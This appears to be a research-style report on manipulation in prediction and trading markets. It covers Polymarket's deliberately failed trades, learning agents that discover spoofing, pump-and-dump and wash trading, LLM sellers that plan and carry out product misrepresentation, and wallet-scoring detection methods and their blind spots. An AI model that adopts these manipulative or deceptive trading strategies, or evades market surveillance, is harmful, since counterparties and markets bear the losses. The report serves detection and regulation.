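Some makers farmed liquidity rewards by making their own matched trades fail before the blockchain completed them. The same trick let traders escape losing bets. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract with an even chance of winning gains 50 cents half the time and loses 50 cents the other half, for an average of zero. If the trader can make only the losing trades fail, the average gain is 25 cents per contract. The person on the other side loses that 25 cents on average, because only their losing trades go through.

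Shen and colleagues counted 2,037,304 failed trades between August 15, 2025, and August 15, 2026. They attributed 994,196 of these (48.8 percent) to deliberate cancellation, based on blockchain evidence that a trader's own action or wallet had caused the failure. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,527 such cases by hand and found no misclassifications. Many of the others came from software errors or trades that collided.

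Many of the failures were repeated attempts to complete the same order, so the deliberate cancellations covered 539,843 orders, worth $141.3 million. Shen and colleagues compared what each order would have cost with what its contracts eventually paid, and found that the traders had avoided a net loss of $103.7 million, or 73 cents per dollar of canceled orders. This is strong evidence that the cancellations were selective, because the gains and losses would have roughly offset each other if trades had failed at random.

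The $103.7 million does not measure profit, however. Many of these traders would presumably not have placed the orders if they had been unable to escape them. They made their money on the winning trades they let through. One address, which traded only five-minute crypto contracts, made trades fail 120 times and let 287 positions settle, of which 286 won.

Trading bots were among the victims because they often act as soon as Polymarket reports a match. In one case, an operator with ten wallets made trades fail after an arbitrage bot, which profits from inconsistent prices, had relied on them. The bot had planned to hold offsetting contracts but was left with only some of them, which it sold at a loss to another wallet. That wallet later redeemed them for $4,415.37. Shen and colleagues warn that AI agents face the same danger and advise treating a match as provisional until the blockchain confirms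 it.

Polymarket changed its system twice in the spring of 2026, with very different results.

| Period | Failed trades |
|---|---|
| August 15, 2025, to the April 28 upgrade | 1,090,017 |
| First week after the April 28 upgrade | 862,423 |
| Rest of the period, to August 15, 2026 | about 85,000 |

The April upgrade blocked only the least common of the four methods the researchers identified for making trades fail. Another then became far more common. On the worst day, 8.5 percent of trades failed, and in one hour on May 4 the figure reached 24.3 percent. That day Polymarket began moving customers to a new kind of wallet that prevents them from withdrawing the money behind a trade before the trade is complete. The daily failure rate fell from about 8 percent to 0.3 percent within two days and averaged 0.04 percent for the rest of the study.

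Polymarket also blocked accounts around the same time, so the wallets may not be the only cause of the improvement. But about 65 percent of the 47,441 addresses linked to deliberate failures appeared in only one failed trade, and blocking an address does little if its owner has already abandoned it. The wallets restricted what every customer could do between a match and its transfer, which probably had more effect.

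The same gap between match and transfer existed for years without causing much trouble. Some NFT marketplaces use a similar design, but NFT prices rarely change in that interval, so traders gain little by backing out. A five-minute Bitcoin contract can go from an even bet to worthless in the same time. Shen and colleagues found 167 other deployments of Polymarket's design, holding at least $23 million of users' money, and confirmed failed trades on four of them.

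### What an agent would find by reading

A trading agent seems most likely to discover the wording opening first, though there is no direct evidence of this. A language model can compare thousands of market titles with their full rules, look up earlier rulings and watch for new clarifications. This requires no special speed or access, and an agent told to find mispriced contracts would quickly find cases where the title and the rules differ. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examines whether language models could help decide UMA disputes, a task that requires much the same skill as predicting their outcomes.

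Late trading is also easy to find, since Polymarket documents that trading continues until resolution. But an agent looking for honest profits would have to compete with faster software for the last cent or two. The opportunity in failed trades would be harder to discover from the rules alone, because an agent would have to study how Polymarket's code interacts with the blockchain. A model with programming tools could do that, though the May upgrade has removed most of the opportunity.

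The suit market's payout depended on how UMA's voters understood its rules, so an agent could not have relied on the rules alone to predict it. An agent that owned UMA tokens could also try to influence the answer. UMA explicitly allows bots to propose answers, dispute them and vote.

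## What learning systems and language models do in markets

A trading agent may be able to exploit a rule and still never do so. Researchers have studied whether agents can find manipulative strategies, what they do when given an ordinary task, and how they behave with real money. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where the designers decide what will be profitable.

### Trained systems that find manipulation

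Much of this research concerns spoofing, in which a trader posts orders they intend to cancel so that others react to the apparent supply or demand. According to a brief description in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), David Byrd trained a trading system that discovered spoofing and a second system that recognized and discouraged it in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022).

How much a learning system discovers depends on what its designers supply. In a 2016 experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, spoofing was one of the available actions, and the system learned only when to use it. Mizuta's 2020 program discovered more, evolving a pump-and-dump strategy in which it pushed a price up and sold to the trend followers who joined in. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes both experiments and adds a new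 one.

Their agent trades one asset for 21 steps and has to end with none of it. It sees only the time, its holdings and the current price, and doesn't know how its trades affect that price. In the simulator, each trade moves the price permanently by

price move = θ × (size of trade)^0.1

where θ is a constant. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it. Because the exponent is so small, large trades move the price hardly more than small ones. Buying one unit twenty times raises the price by 20θ, but selling all twenty units at once lowers it by only 1.35θ. A trader can therefore buy gradually and sell everything near the top. Each trade also has a cost that grows with the square of its size, which keeps the profitable trades small.

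After 500 practice runs, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. The table compares its average gain with that of two planners that had the correct formula. One also had the constants, while the other estimated them from sample trades. Gains are in ten-thousandths of the simulator's currency, and an asterisk marks a gain that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers tested the estimating planner differently, so its rows have no asterisks.

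| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 practice runs | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Planner with estimates from 500 trades | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Planner with estimates from 5,000 trades | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Planner with full knowledge | 48 | 25 | 23* |

When both had the same small amount of data, the agent made small gains while the estimating planner lost heavily. An owner could therefore end up with a manipulative strategy without understanding how prices respond to trades.

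But the scoring formula and a forced final trade largely dictated this pattern, though the agent did find a workable size and pace for its trades. The rules forced it to sell at the end, and the formula that scored its actions gave it credit for buying in every earlier step. When the researchers reversed that part of the formula, the agent learned to sell first and buy back later, which is equally profitable in this market.

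The agent's success also required an unusually calm market. No method made a convincing gain at the highest volatility in the table, which matches that of Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The agent's gains were distinguishable from chance only when prices were less than a fifth as volatile. In the model, volatility doesn't change the average gain from a given strategy, but it makes the strategy harder to learn and its profit harder to detect in 1,000 test runs.

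### An agent that learned to wash trade

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a stock market with one large trader and 20,000 small traders who tend to follow recent price moves. A small neural network decided each day how much the large trader would buy and how much it would sell. An evolutionary method tried 40 versions of the network at a time and used the most successful ones to generate the next 40, for 800 generations.

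The resulting agent followed a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38, sold for 130, and let the price recover for 28. Over 2,000 trading days it completed 8 to 11 cycles and returned 37.7 percent on average and 51 percent at best. The average is only about 4 percent a year, because 2,000 trading days are roughly eight years. Buying and holding the shares lost 33.4 percent, since the simulated price tends to drift back to its starting level.

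The agent had learned to wash trade, and it did so during the 38 days of simultaneous buying and selling. The designers had assumed that such trades push the price up, but this price effect didn't help the agent make money. When the researchers switched off the effect without retraining the agent, its average return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 percent.

The cycle depended on how prices respond to orders. In this market, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. When Zhou and colleagues analyzed a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycle disappeared if the price moved in proportion to order size, but survived without the small traders. The assumption that price moves grow more slowly than order size is reasonable, since measurements of real markets find the same pattern. Tsaknaki and colleagues used a much more extreme version of this assumption.

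The study's supplement mentions a bonus in the training score for completing cycles, but the main text describes the score as simply the final portfolio return. Retraining without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles and higher profits, so the bonus doesn't explain the result.

Neither simulator included a rebate or a liquidity reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, where they trained a "manipulator" on the hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Its score included a bonus for every change in its position, so it was directly rewarded for heavy trading and did not have to discover that strategy itself. A venue's payments for volume could act as the same kind of bonus.

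### Language models with ordinary tasks

A brokerage customer is more likely to ask an agent to buy some shares than to manipulate a price. Nandi and colleagues therefore gave ordinary trading tasks to two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated order book. Haiku traded in 1,440 sessions and Sonnet in 240. The model had to buy 40 lots cheaply in half of the sessions and act as a market maker in the rest, offering to buy and sell while keeping its position within 30 lots. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could act once a minute. Half of the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

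Software then searched the order records for self-matches and for three patterns that resemble spoofing, such as a large order that the model canceled soon after trading in the opposite direction. Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts in 15 sessions, all for self-matches and without pre-trade controls in place. The table also shows the models' two-sided trading, measured as the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold.

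| Model and prompt | Sessions with a self-match, no controls | Average lots, no controls | Average lots, strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

The self-matches look accidental, since neither task rewarded trading volume and the models had nothing to gain from them. A market maker has to keep replacing its orders as the price moves. If it leaves an old offer to sell at $20.01 in the book and then offers to buy at $20.02, it trades with itself. Sonnet traded much more than Haiku and often quoted at several prices at once, which probably gave it more chances to run into its own orders.

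The basic pre-trade controls rejected very large orders, orders at a third price level on the same side, and orders that would trade against the account's own. The stricter version also capped the total size of an account's waiting orders. Self-matches fell to zero under both versions because the controls made them impossible. Sonnet still sent orders that would have traded against its own, and the controls rejected 16 of them, so a clean record under these controls is not evidence that the model has improved.

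The stricter controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent. Of the 89 orders they rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches, and 9 exceeded the cap on total size. A venue that blocked only self-matches would probably have lost much less of Sonnet's trading.

The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of trading. But it cut Haiku's trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit, since Haiku rarely traded with itself.

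These results cover two models from one company, with one wording of each prompt. They are good evidence that a language model can break a conduct rule without being told to, but they don't show what the same models would do if each self-match earned a rebate.

### A direct request to evade surveillance

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a pattern of orders that would profit from moving the price without triggering an alert. The prompt explained the controls and the exact alert rules. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, saying the task was to tune a spoofing strategy to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers didn't try other wordings.

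An owner who wants to collect rewards does not need to ask so openly. The owner could write "Keep orders in this market and earn as much of the daily reward as you can," which an honest market maker might also write. A model could follow that request by posting orders that are useless to takers, and no one could tell from the request that the owner wanted this. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how Sonnet would handle a reward program.

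A language model's refusals also don't limit other kinds of software. Nandi and colleagues ran simple search programs that tried many patterns of orders and kept the best. The programs found patterns that benefited from moving the price and raised no alerts in the simulator, but these patterns still lost money overall because the price moves only reduced their trading losses. When the researchers replayed some of the patterns on real share-price movements without any controls, they raised alerts in more than half of the test periods.

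A separate detector trained on examples caught the patterns in all 2,400 test sessions. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of an honest large market maker, whose frequent order changes looked similar. Its perfect detection rate probably overstates its ability, because its training examples came from the same family of patterns as the test.

### What models say and what they do

In other simulated markets, language models can gain by exploiting a rule. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play both sellers and buyers in an online marketplace. An honest sale earns the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns the seller $6 and costs the buyer $4. In the basic version of the market, only public ratings discourage sellers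 from doing this.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings no longer matter. About 63 percent showed an intention to abandon a bad reputation and return under a new identity, much as reward harvesters open new accounts. But in an average run, sellers misrepresented the product in only 46 of 357 sales (13 percent). The plans mostly concerned particular moments, so they are a poor guide to how often the sellers cheat overall.

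In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, set at $8 for a high-quality product. A buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit minus a $1 fee, which turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 of 462, and sellers' total profits rose by about a third. Like a cap on rebates, the deposit makes abuse unprofitable without requiring anyone to determine the seller's intent.

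However, the amount of cheating depended heavily on the setup. When the researchers let sellers exchange messages and added financial pressures meant to tempt them, misrepresented sales in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Each condition had only five runs with a single model. The study shows that a language model can exploit a weak rule without being instructed to, but not how often other models would do so.

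An audit of apparent cartels gives another reason to distrust stated plans. Earlier studies had found that language models sometimes set prices as high as a cartel would. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) looked for this punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. The two markets were otherwise identical at that point, so they could attribute a difference in the rival's next price to the cut.

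Nine language models set prices without special training or instructions to retaliate. GPT-5.2 was the only one that retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of theirs but never retaliated. Many of the apparent cartels came from crude pricing habits. Multiplying all prices by ten, as if the currency had changed, altered how cartel-like the results looked in six of seven cases.

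### What training adds to a language model

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by trial and error. They trained some against a rival that kept undercutting them, and these models learned to match its price cuts. Two copies of such a model often kept prices high and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, though nobody had trained them to cooperate. In four of nine runs, the copies punished a 10 percent price cut enough to make it unprofitable. This could matter in real markets if many owners use agents built on the same model.

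A short, costly price war would have worked better against the undercutting rival, but the models never learned to start one on their own. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies per run, too rarely for training to strengthen it. When the researchers inserted a price war into a tenth of the replies, the models learned it every time. Simpler learning programs, which try every available price and had about thirty times as much practice, found it in 49 of 50 runs.

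A language model trained on trading profits could miss a loophole in a reward program for the same reason, because it never places the orders that would collect the money. But ordinary orders earn rebates and liquidity rewards, so an agent would encounter them far more often than these models encountered a price war. Mentioning the program in the prompt can also lead the model to try exploiting it.

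### Trials with real money

The largest trial with real money ran from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with ether, and the accounts traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on online popularity (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 2026). The researchers belong to the laboratory that built the platform. Each account had its own agent, which ran on the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-235B and could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes. Users could adjust settings and write instructions but could not trade directly, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same trial.

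The agents traded about $20 million in total. The median account ended with about half of its starting value, and only 16 percent made a profit. Agents built on one model can act almost in unison without any plan to do so, as when 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour on March 1. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so buying and reselling a token cost nearly 5 percent, and trading just to generate volume would have been ruinous without a large reward.

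Smaller trials have compared different models. In Prediction Arena, six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that each lost between 16 and 31 percent. Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that they could only open, hold or close positions. They therefore had little opportunity to collect rewards by posting orders on both sides of the book.

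The headline results from these trials include no case of a language model harvesting a venue's rewards without being told to, and the other studies discussed above document none with real money. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the trials tested trading skill and two of the three gave the models little reason or opportunity to harvest rewards. Kalshi has paid for both volume and waiting orders, so a trial there could reveal harvesting if the models' accounts qualified and someone checked their orders for it. Owners who run such agents privately also have no reason to publish what they do.

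The poor results might even make harvesting more likely. An agent that keeps losing money on its predictions but receives a steady reward for its waiting orders has good reason to concentrate on the reward. An agent told to maximize profit could reach that conclusion from its account statement alone.

The way a platform presents information could also steer agents toward rewards. Barton and colleagues studied a second system, which ran mostly on simulated money from June to August. Its agents saw a list of the three contracts that had risen most. They chose the third-ranked contract about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was much the same but not on the list. If a platform lists reward rates beside each market, agents may similarly favor the markets that pay most.

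### Why accidents and deliberate gaming need different remedies

An accidental self-match gains the owner nothing, so neither the owner nor the agent has a reason to get around a rule that blocks it. Rejecting any order that would cause one solves the problem with little downside. The block belongs in the software that handles orders, because giving the model information isn't enough. In TradeGauntlet, Sonnet could see a list of its own open orders each time it acted and still traded against them.

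Barton and colleagues found something similar with risk. They required agents to work out how far the price would have to move to wipe out a position. Fewer than half did so, and those that did took positions of the same size anyway. Those agents also lost whole positions more often, 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the rest.

Blocking self-trades within one account isn't enough when an owner runs several agents, since each may know only its own orders. Two trading programs that Coinbase once ran on its own exchange traded with each other in this way. The block has to cover all of the owner's agents, and the owner is usually best placed to set it up.

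Blocking self-matches does not stop deliberate gaming, because an owner can use another account, as Gu did, and many kinds of gaming involve no self-match. Rebate caps and average settlement prices are more reliable because they change what the agent can gain.

Owners can also leave rebates and rewards out of the training score, so that the agent has no reason to seek them. But this would discourage honest market making in quiet markets too. A narrower fix is to leave out only the payments earned on self-matches.

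A venue that treats all self-trading as deliberate and expels the market makers responsible will lose useful ones, possibly including a third of those that behave like Sonnet. But if it treats every self-match as a harmless error, a wash trader can keep trying until a wash trade gets through.

An owner or a venue could distinguish accidental self-matches from those made for a reward by adapting Tran and Yu's method. This would mean running the same agent in two copies of a simulated market, only one of which pays for volume. If self-matches are equally common in both, they are probably accidents. If they are more common in the market that pays, the agent is responding to the payment. TradeGauntlet covers only the market without a payment. A venue can't copy its real market, but it could compare an agent's self-matches before and after a reward program begins.

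Accidental self-trading can also become a strategy over time, without anyone choosing it. If an agent that learns by trial and error trades with itself by accident and receives a reward for the volume, training will make the same orders more likely. Venues therefore have good reason to withhold rewards from all self-matches, including clearly accidental ones.

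## What exchanges and regulators can detect

A venue can refuse to pay for self-matches only if it knows that two accounts have the same owner. Often nobody holds all the records needed to find out. In the Gu case, each broker saw only one side of the trades, and the exchange saw no names.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | its own customers' names, orders and trades | what the same people do at other brokers |
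| Venue | every order and trade on its own book | trading elsewhere, and sometimes the customer behind a broker's order |
| Regulator | records from many venues, with names on request | venues outside its authority |
| Public, on a blockchain | every completed trade, by wallet | the wallets' owners, and orders that never traded |

The blockchain records Polymarket's trades but leaves out orders that never traded. Outsiders can therefore search the history for wash trades, but only Polymarket can check for makers who collect liquidity rewards on orders that takers can't use.

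### The audit trail for US stocks and options

For US stocks and options, regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail to combine the partial records. It is a database of orders and trades from all the exchanges and their brokers. In its *Comment Letter on Concept Release* (2026), CAT LLC, the company that runs the database for the exchanges, traces the database's origin to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered in under an hour. The SEC concluded that it couldn't fully analyze that day with the records it had.

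Before the consolidated audit trail existed, investigators asked brokers for customers' trades and merged the answers with separate records from the stock and options markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this work as slow and prone to error. The audit trail, which the exchanges declared complete in July 2024, is now the only source that gives regulators individual orders across all these markets. It collected 154 trillion events in 2024.

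For wash trades, the main benefit is that orders sent through different brokers appear in one database, with a code for each customer that is meant to be the same at every broker. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove names, addresses and years of birth for privacy reasons. Regulators can still link trades through the code, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes US rules, but they have to request the account details separately. An investigator could therefore see that one customer was on both sides of a trade before knowing who the customer was.

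Some brokers want the code abolished too. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, told the SEC that surveillance could rely on each firm's own account numbers. Trades like Gu's would then appear to come from two customers at two brokers until somebody asked for names. Even with the code, the accounts he borrowed would have appeared to belong to other people.

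In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and fund it through Congress, while collecting substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. That hardly matters for a wash trade that takes several seconds, but it could leave investigators unsure which of two fast agents acted first.

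### Markets outside the audit trail

No single database appears to follow each order and customer across venues for futures, event contracts or cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. US futures exchanges, including Kalshi, must keep their own audit trails, and the CFTC collects data from them. Crypto trading is even harder to track because much of it takes place on foreign exchanges.

The gap matters most when someone trades in one market to win a contract in another. To prove who pushed Bitcoin's price before a Polymarket contract settled, an investigator would need both Binance's customer records and the identities behind the Polymarket wallets. If an event contract settles on a US share index, the SEC has the stock orders and the CFTC oversees the contract. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* reports that experts expect an agreement the two agencies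 signed in March 2026 to speed up data sharing.

### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Outsiders can do some of the detection themselves when trades are recorded on a blockchain. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Columbia University, analyzed Polymarket's order-book trades from November 2022 to October 2025. The data covered about 1.3 million wallets and 29 billion contracts worth $15.5 billion. The researchers looked for wallets that kept opening and closing positions, mainly with other wallets that did the same. Unlike the study of Bitcoin settlement, theirs didn't select wallets by their profits.

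Their method has three steps:

1. Give each wallet a starting score. A wallet closes a position when it gets rid of at least 99.5 percent of its largest holding in a market before settlement. Its starting score is the share of its trading volume in markets where it did this at least once. A wallet that closes in every market starts at 1, and one that always waits for settlement starts at 0.
2. Update the score from the wallet's trading partners. The new score is half the starting score plus half the partners' average score, with more weight on partners it traded with more. The calculation repeats for every wallet until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds on Polymarket.
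3. Flag a trade if both wallets score at or above a cutoff. Each market gets its own cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99, chosen so that the flagged wallets do as little of their trading as possible with anyone else. If more than 10 percent of their trading is with others at every possible cutoff, the method flags nothing in that market.

Many honest traders sell before settlement, so the first step can't separate them from wash traders. Positions that traders opened and later closed accounted for two-thirds of all volume. The second step separates wallets that close positions by trading with the general public from those that close them by trading with each other.

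Suppose four wallets, A, B, M and R, trade in one market. A and B have the same owner. M belongs to an honest market maker that soon sells whatever it buys, and R belongs to an ordinary customer who holds contracts until settlement.

| Pair | Contracts traded |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95 |
| A and M | 5 |
| B and M | 5 |
| M and R | 90 |

A, B and M start at 1 because they close their positions, and R starts at 0. M does 10 percent of its trading with A and B and 90 percent with R, so its score after one round is

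½ × 1 + ½ × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0) = 0.55

The others follow in the same way. M's score rises again in the next round because R's has risen, and the swings shrink until the scores settle.

| Wallet | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| M | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| R | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

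M behaves like A and B but ends well below the lowest cutoff, because its main customer holds to settlement. The method flags the 95 contracts that A and B traded with each other but not the 10 they traded with M. Those 10 are 9.5 percent of A and B's combined 105, just under the 10 percent limit. If M had traded one more contract with each of them, the share would have exceeded the limit and the method would have flagged nothing.

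The example also shows how the method could wrongly flag honest traders. If R were a customer whose software always sells before settlement, all four wallets would start at 1 and stay there, and M and its customer would have the same scores as A and B. M scores low only because R holds until settlement, so the method is least reliable in markets where bots trade mostly with other bots.

### A quarter of Polymarket's volume

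Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24.2 percent of all contracts traded over the three years. The flagged share of weekly volume was small until the middle of 2024, rose to nearly 60 percent in December, fell below 5 percent by May 2025, and was back at about 20 percent in early October, when the data end. The share varied just as much by type of market.

| Market type | Flagged, whole period | Highest week | Week of |
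|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% | October 21, 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95% | March 24, 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60% | December 23, 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% | October 6, 2025 |

These percentages are based on the number of contracts rather than their dollar value, so contracts that cost a fraction of a cent have a large effect on them. The market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election was Polymarket's fifth largest by number of contracts, with 326.5 million, but those contracts cost only $2.6 million in total. The method flagged 98.5 percent of them.

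Fewer than a tenth of the venue's markets had any trades flagged as wash trading. The three largest markets, all about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and the 2024 US presidential election, had none. But Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, the firm that dYdX hired to detect wash trading, had estimated that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was probably wash trading. Chaos Labs had looked for wallets whose volume was large compared with their holdings, after removing likely market makers.

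The method flagged nothing in these three markets because no cutoff kept the suspects' trading with outsiders below 10 percent, as its rule requires. The zero therefore contradicts Chaos Labs less than it seems to. Wash traders in a busy market may trade with strangers more often, which would make them harder to distinguish from other traders. Chaos Labs' one-third estimate is hard to judge without its full calculations, so the amount of wash trading in Polymarket's most famous market remains unknown.

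### How well the method works

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues checked their results indirectly. Their best evidence comes from direct transfers between wallets, which their detection scores don't use. One network of 1,028 wallets traded $407 million of contracts, almost all in sports, and lost $511 in total. Much of its money came from one wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The method flagged 99.9 percent of the trading inside this network.

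The scores also don't use speed or price, yet wallets with high scores traded as one would expect wash traders to. Among wallets that closed positions, 44 percent of the high scorers typically did so within a minute, compared with 6 percent of the low scorers. An older method, which searches for closed loops of trades that return every trader to their starting position, found only about a quarter of the volume that the new method flagged. An outsider who takes even one order breaks such a loop.

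These checks mostly show that the method catches suspicious groups, and they provide less evidence about how many honest traders it flags. The best evidence that it flags few is that even a loose cutoff of 0.8 flagged almost nothing before June 2024. Honest bots were presumably trading by then, so a method that often misclassified them as wash traders would have flagged them. But bots may have traded less with each other in those years. Crypto's highest week came after Polymarket had begun to list many contracts that last an hour or less, and honest software could account for part of that peak.

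Market makers and arbitrage bots are the honest traders most at risk of being wrongly flagged. On Intrade, an earlier prediction market, two of the largest traders in the 2012 US presidential race were doing arbitrage, and they closed more than half of their positions within the same second. Other detectors have similar trouble. The one in TradeGauntlet, for example, flagged an honest market maker. Sirolly and colleagues reduce the risk by scoring each wallet on all of its markets, so two unrelated traders who repeatedly trade with each other in one quiet market don't get high scores for that alone.

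The total also depends on the cutoff. A fixed cutoff of 0.99 flags 18 percent of all volume, and 0.9 flags 29 percent. A quarter is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could lie outside that range because both cutoffs missed some wash traders. One cluster of 1,816 wallets traded 21 million contracts without being flagged. In one market, the wallet at the cluster's center held back at least 3,000 contracts while it traded the rest back and forth, and sold its whole position only afterward. The method also caught only 9 percent of the trading within a group of 890 wallets that had traded $79 million of contracts.

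Traders would adapt further if Polymarket used the method to withhold rewards. To counter this, the starting score could instead measure how much money a wallet ties up, and for how long, per contract traded. Wash traders want a lot of volume from little money, so looking normal on that measure would cost them more than leaving a few contracts unsold.

### Why intent is harder to see

The rulebook of CME, the futures exchange, defines a wash trade partly by the trader's lack of "intent to take a bona fide market position." A trade record shows the price, size, time and accounts, but not why anyone traded, so Claude Sonnet's accidental self-matches would look the same as a harvester's first attempts.

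Repeated trades can make an innocent explanation implausible. In one Polymarket market, two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. They belonged to a group of 200 wallets with similar names that traded $113 million of contracts and lost $57.86. Someone betting on the outcomes would have won or lost far more. Unfilled orders rarely give such clear evidence, since honest market makers cancel orders too.

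A language model trading for its owner leaves records that a human trader doesn't. The prompt shows what the owner asked for, and the request log shows what the model read and did, in order. Suppose an agent reads a reward program's terms, checks each day's payment, and then moves its orders to the hours when nobody else trades. The log would be strong evidence that it was pursuing the reward, even if the owner had written only "maximize profit."

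The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, several models wrote about retaliating against rivals but never did. A model could also collect a reward without mentioning it. Investigators would do better to compare the reasoning with the agent's orders, or to test a saved copy of the agent with and without the reward. The second test isn't possible with a human trader.

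Scripts and trained networks leave no written record of reasoning, though a script's code may show its purpose directly. For a trained network, the closest evidence of purpose is the formula used to score it during training, which would at least show whether rebates or rewards counted as gains.

Access to an agent's prompt and reasoning is also a problem. When a customer connects an outside agent to a broker, the broker receives the agent's orders and data requests, but the prompt and reasoning stay with the owner or the company that runs the model. The owner may be able to edit or delete them. A broker that supplies its own agent, as Robinhood now does, is in a better position to keep the full record. Even a full record can leave out what the owner wanted, because the owner never had to type it.

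### One owner or many

A venue that verifies its customers can compare names, addresses and bank accounts. On a blockchain, investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as when wallets were created. In the cluster that was never flagged, more than 1,800 wallets were created within the same 18 minutes one December morning. Direct payments between wallets are stronger evidence of a common owner, but the trail often ends when the money passes through a large crypto exchange, which mixes it with other customers' funds.

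Similar behavior is becoming weaker evidence that accounts share an owner, as more people use the same few models. The 1,544 agents that bought the same token within an hour had different owners. Surveillance software that links accounts by their timing and order sizes could wrongly attribute such agents to one person. It could also fail to link five agents that one person runs on five different models.

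Checking who trades with whom can help detect wash trading. Agents that make similar decisions tend to want the same side of a trade at the same time, so they seldom trade with each other, whereas wash trading requires them to take opposite sides. If ten agents make up 5 percent of a market's volume and take whatever orders they find, only around 5 percent of their trades should be with each other. If the figure is 90 percent, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. This comparison wouldn't detect agents that jointly push up a price, because they would all be buying from outsiders.

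### The CFTC's capacity

The CFTC has fewer staff to oversee a fast-growing set of markets. According to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026), the agency had 21 percent fewer employees at the end of 2025 than its average over the previous ten years, and brought nearly 80 percent fewer enforcement actions that year than its annual average for the decade.

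The drop in cases partly reflects a change in policy. A former enforcement lawyer told NPR that the CFTC's acting chair in 2025 had ordered staff to close their crypto cases. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how much misconduct the agency could detect if it tried. The CFTC said it expected to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026. Congress's Government Accountability Office planned to start investigating the staff cuts in December.

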